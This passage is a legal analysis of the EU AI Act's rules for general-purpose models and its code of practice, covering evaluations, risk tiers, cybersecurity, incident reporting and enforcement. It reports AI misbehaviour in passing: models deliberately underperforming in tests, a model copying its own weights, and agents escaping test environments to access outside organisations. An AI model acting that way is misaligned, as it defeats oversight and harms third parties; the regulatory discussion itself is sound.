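*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits its signatories to much more. They run a full assessment before release and lighter tests throughout the model's life. Testers get access to the version with the fewest safeguards and try to bring out everything the model can do, at least as well as a likely attacker could. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms during tests. Under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

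Signatories must also involve independent external evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter because the European Commission acknowledges that the field of external evaluation is still developing and that evaluators may initially use inconsistent methods.

### Assessing and mitigating risk

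The provider must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. The Act does not specify which risks to look for or how much risk is acceptable.

Samwald and colleagues answer the first question with four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
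- harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for others, and the examples they have to consider include discrimination, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power.

The code prescribes a method for deciding whether risk is acceptable but does not set an acceptable level. For each of the four risks, the company defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It explains which safeguards each tier requires, adds a safety margin and proceeds only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

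The company thus decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, which is the weakest part of the arrangement. The AI Office does at least see its reasoning. Signatories must finalise their general safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. By the time they release a model, they also send the AI Office a report justifying the decision to proceed. They generally update this report every six months for their most capable models.

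### Cybersecurity

The provider must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Whether protection is adequate depends on the attacker, and the requirement does not specify one.

Each signatory to the code names the attackers it intends to keep out. Samwald and colleagues require the list to include at least insiders and non-state groups. They define a non-state group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. Insiders include the model itself, in case it tries to copy its own weights elsewhere. State intelligence services are not on the minimum list, so a company has to plan for them only if it expects them to attack.

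Signatories keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, check at least every six months who has access, and restrict entry to data centres. This commitment does not cover a model that is less capable than one already available for download, and it ends when the signatory publishes the weights.

### Serious incidents

The provider must also track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act does not set a deadline in days for models. The term "serious incident" is also problematic, because Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, whereas Article 55 concerns models.

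The definition of "serious incident" mentions only AI systems, whereas the definition of "provider" in Article 3(3), as in the German text in Medienanstalt RLP's *Begriffsbestimmungen* (2025), covers anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model. A strict reader could conclude that a model provider has nothing to report until a finished product causes harm. But models reach people through systems, so in most cases the definition of "serious incident" still works if the provider traces the harm back to its model. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) applies the listed harms directly to Article 55. The definition does not work when something goes badly wrong with the model before any system is involved.

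The code's deadlines for an initial report run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough.

| Result of the model's involvement | Initial report | Harm listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days | No |
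| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights law | 15 days | Yes |

Samwald and colleagues also require an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### A worked case: stolen weights

Suppose the developer of the 405-billion-parameter model keeps its weights private, and an intruder copies them from its servers. The company finds out on a Monday. Nobody has been hurt, and the model still works normally for customers.

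On a strict reading of the Act, the theft is not a serious incident, because no AI system has malfunctioned and none of the listed harms has occurred. One could call it serious harm to property, but that argument is weak because the company still has its own copy. The result is odd, because the European Commission names theft among the things that Article 55's cybersecurity duty should prevent, yet the most obvious failure of that duty would not trigger the reporting duty in the same article.

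A signatory to the code would have to report by Saturday what happened, which model was involved and how the company is responding. It could object that, under the code's own glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over competing interpretations. But Samwald and colleagues expressly mention the theft of weights, and accepting the objection would leave those words with little effect. A company that has not signed has no five-day deadline and could argue that it need not report at all, though it would be taking a considerable risk.

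The theft alone does not prove that security was inadequate. The company will struggle to defend its measures if the intruder was a small criminal group of the kind every signatory must plan for, but it has a better defence if the intruder was a foreign intelligence service it had no reason to expect.

The company also has to revisit its risk assessment. Filters on its own servers don't restrain someone who runs the model elsewhere. A thief can retrain the stolen copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the company cannot recall it. If someone later uses the copy to shut down a power grid, the Act lists that kind of harm, and a signatory has two days to report it after learning that its model was involved.

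## Using a code of practice to show compliance

Many of the specific rules described so far, such as the five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights, are in the code of practice, not the Act. Signing the code is voluntary. A provider that signs and follows it has a recognised way of showing the AI Office that it complies with the Act, but can still face enforcement.

### How a code comes about

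Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes of practice at EU level. It may invite providers and national authorities to take part. Academics, civil society groups, downstream providers and independent experts may also contribute. The codes should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

The Act required the first code to be ready by 2 May 2025 (*Article 56*). The independent experts who wrote it finished on 10 July. Without an adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could have imposed common rules through an implementing act, a binding measure it adopts under a procedure involving a committee of member states. Méndez, a colleague of Feiler's at Baker McKenzie, dates the Commission's approval of the code to 1 August.

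This approval was a finding that the code was adequate. Under Article 56(6), the AI Office and the AI Board, which consists of member state representatives, originally made that assessment together. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the decision to the Commission from 27 July 2026, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

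### Reliance, presumption and general validity

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow providers to rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider points to the measures it has taken under the code as evidence that it meets its duties. The Commission can still find that the provider did not carry out the measures properly, or that they were not enough.

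A harmonised standard has a stronger effect than a code of practice. European standardisation bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one benefits from a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers. The Commission would then have to show why the provider was nevertheless in breach. Common specifications adopted by the Commission under Article 41 can have the same effect. Recital 41 of the Omnibus expressly denies codes this presumption and describes them as having "limited legal effect".

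Until July 2026, a third possibility was for the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" within the EU. The Act did not define the term, which also appears in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Codes under the GDPR remain voluntary even when they have general validity, so the better reading is that approval would have recognised the code throughout the EU without binding companies that had not signed it. The Omnibus removed the power, so the question no longer matters in practice. SpringLex, a website that reproduces the 2024 Act, shows the old wording, so online copies may be out of date.

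If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission can still replace it with binding common rules under Article 56(9), but it can no longer give an adequate code general validity.

The Omnibus also resolves a doubt about what "approved" means. Under Article 53(4), a provider that does not adhere to an "approved" code or follow a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Before the amendment, a strict reader could have argued that only an implementing act counted as approval, so signing a code that the Commission had merely assessed as adequate achieved little. Recital 41 now confirms that providers should be able to rely on such codes. But lawmakers left the word "approved" in Article 53(4). The recital also refers to Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, where it evidently means Article 55(2).

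Feiler, Forgó and Nebel discuss Article 56 in at most four pages, starting on page 299 of the English edition. Both editions predate the Omnibus, so readers need to check any passage on general validity against the new text.

### Are signatories "deemed to comply"?

The Act does not support the claim, sometimes made in summaries of it, that signatories of a code of practice are "deemed to comply". Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards give them a presumption of conformity. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments made in codes into account when it sets a fine, which would make little sense if it could not fine signatories.

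Signing the code is also only a promise to follow it. Jones Day (2025) advised providers hoping to rely on the code to start implementing its measures. The code also does not cover every duty. Its copyright chapter deals with the copyright policy, but the public summary of training content has its own mandatory template, so a company could follow all three chapters and still breach Article 53 by failing to publish the summary. If Veale and Quintais are right about the code's misstatements, the company could even breach a duty that the code does cover.

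### Sign everything, sign part or sign nothing

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code, though Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, the AI Office focuses on whether signatories keep their commitments, so they know fairly well what it will ask. In return, they accept some commitments that go beyond the wording of the Act, such as those on infringing output and external evaluators.

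Providers can also sign individual chapters. Article 56(7) allows a provider whose models carry no systemic risk to adhere to a code only for the duties in Article 53. The developer of the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would therefore sign the chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on safety and security.

xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright provisions as overreach. Article 56(7) does not mention signing only some chapters, but there is no obvious objection to it, because the Act deals with reliance on codes in separate provisions for the general duties and for systemic risk. xAI must show by other means that it meets the documentation and copyright duties.

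Meta did not sign any part of the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. A company that does not sign has to explain its own measures to the Commission and persuade it that they are adequate. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing those measures with the code's, and warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

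The code is thus the benchmark even for companies that reject it. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, infers from the AI Office's first requests that the office expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act is less strict, since it requires non-signatories to comply with Articles 53 and 55 but not with the code's chapters. A non-signatory could reasonably refuse, for example, to treat the code's measures on infringing output as mandatory.

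Signing the code makes little difference to the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model under the Apache licence, because that developer has so few duties to show compliance with. The developer of the 405-billion-parameter model has much more to gain from signing, because Article 55 is so vague that, without the code, the developer would have to justify its own choice of tests, risk levels and security measures.

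### What the Commission can do if it doubts compliance

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, which it exercises through the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act but cannot take over a case against a model provider.

| Article | Power | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The request states its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
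| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through an API or to the source code | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating systemic risk |
| 93 | Require compliance measures or risk mitigation; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary; mitigation requires serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation |
| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

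Before requiring a measure under Article 93, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing access to its model, ignoring a required measure or giving misleading information, even if the model did not breach the Act. The provider has the right to see the Commission's preliminary findings and respond before any fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

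The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with €2 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €60 million, while one with €20 million risks up to €15 million, or three quarters of its annual turnover. Fines must be proportionate, so the second company would be unlikely to pay the maximum. But small companies that break the rules on AI *systems* have a firmer safeguard, because the lower of the two limits applies to them. The Omnibus extended that safeguard to somewhat larger companies but did not change Article 101.

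### What else the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus left the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and the Commission's powers over models in Articles 88 to 94 unchanged, but gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. With some exceptions, the AI Office can now enter the EU premises of such a provider, copy its records and question its staff. Many large model developers also sell a chatbot built on their own model, so as system providers they may face inspections that Chapter V does not provide for. Article 75a restricts the use of what inspectors find to the purposes of the AI Act. Since Chapter V is part of the Act, the AI Office could argue that it may use that evidence in a case about the model.

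Another change helps the CV-screening company from the earlier example. Article 25(4), on written agreements with suppliers, now expressly mentions suppliers of AI models, and breaching it can lead to a fine. This will give the company more leverage when it negotiates with a large model developer. But the Omnibus postponed the rules for this kind of high-risk system, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027.

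### The first months of enforcement

The Commission announced a new 38-person enforcement team two days before its powers took effect, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. It also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

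The AI Office opened three reporting channels at the same time. Downstream providers can complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, and people working with a model provider can report violations confidentially. The third channel, a general complaint tool, is for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A newspaper that believes a developer ignored its opt-out therefore has no dedicated channel for complaining about the model, although it can use the contact point that signatories to the code must offer.

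In August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators and how they monitor use after release.

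The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. Euractiv explains that if a company does not respond, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine.

The requests followed incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

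dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic by 9 October. Constantin, citing Euronews, adds that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. These reports describe requests for information, not fines or orders to withdraw a model.

### Does the Act cover testing before release?

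Constantin reports that some lawyers doubt the AI Office can act on incidents during testing. They argue that testing falls under the Act's research exemption, Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. On that reading, a developer that contains an unreleased model badly does not breach Chapter V, even if the model breaks into another company's servers.

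The exclusion is broad but hard to treat as absolute. Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use, and Article 52 can require a provider to notify the Commission before training is complete. Lawmakers clearly meant to regulate some of what happens before release. One way to reconcile the provisions is to hold a provider responsible for the risks of development only once it releases the model. The AI Office could then examine how the provider had tested the model, but would have no power over a model that was never released.

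The exemption offers less protection if the model was already on the market when the company tested it. The outcome of a case like OpenAI's or Anthropic's may therefore depend on when the model was released. Both companies also have other models on the EU market, so the AI Office can ask how they secure and test those without first deciding how far the exemption extends.
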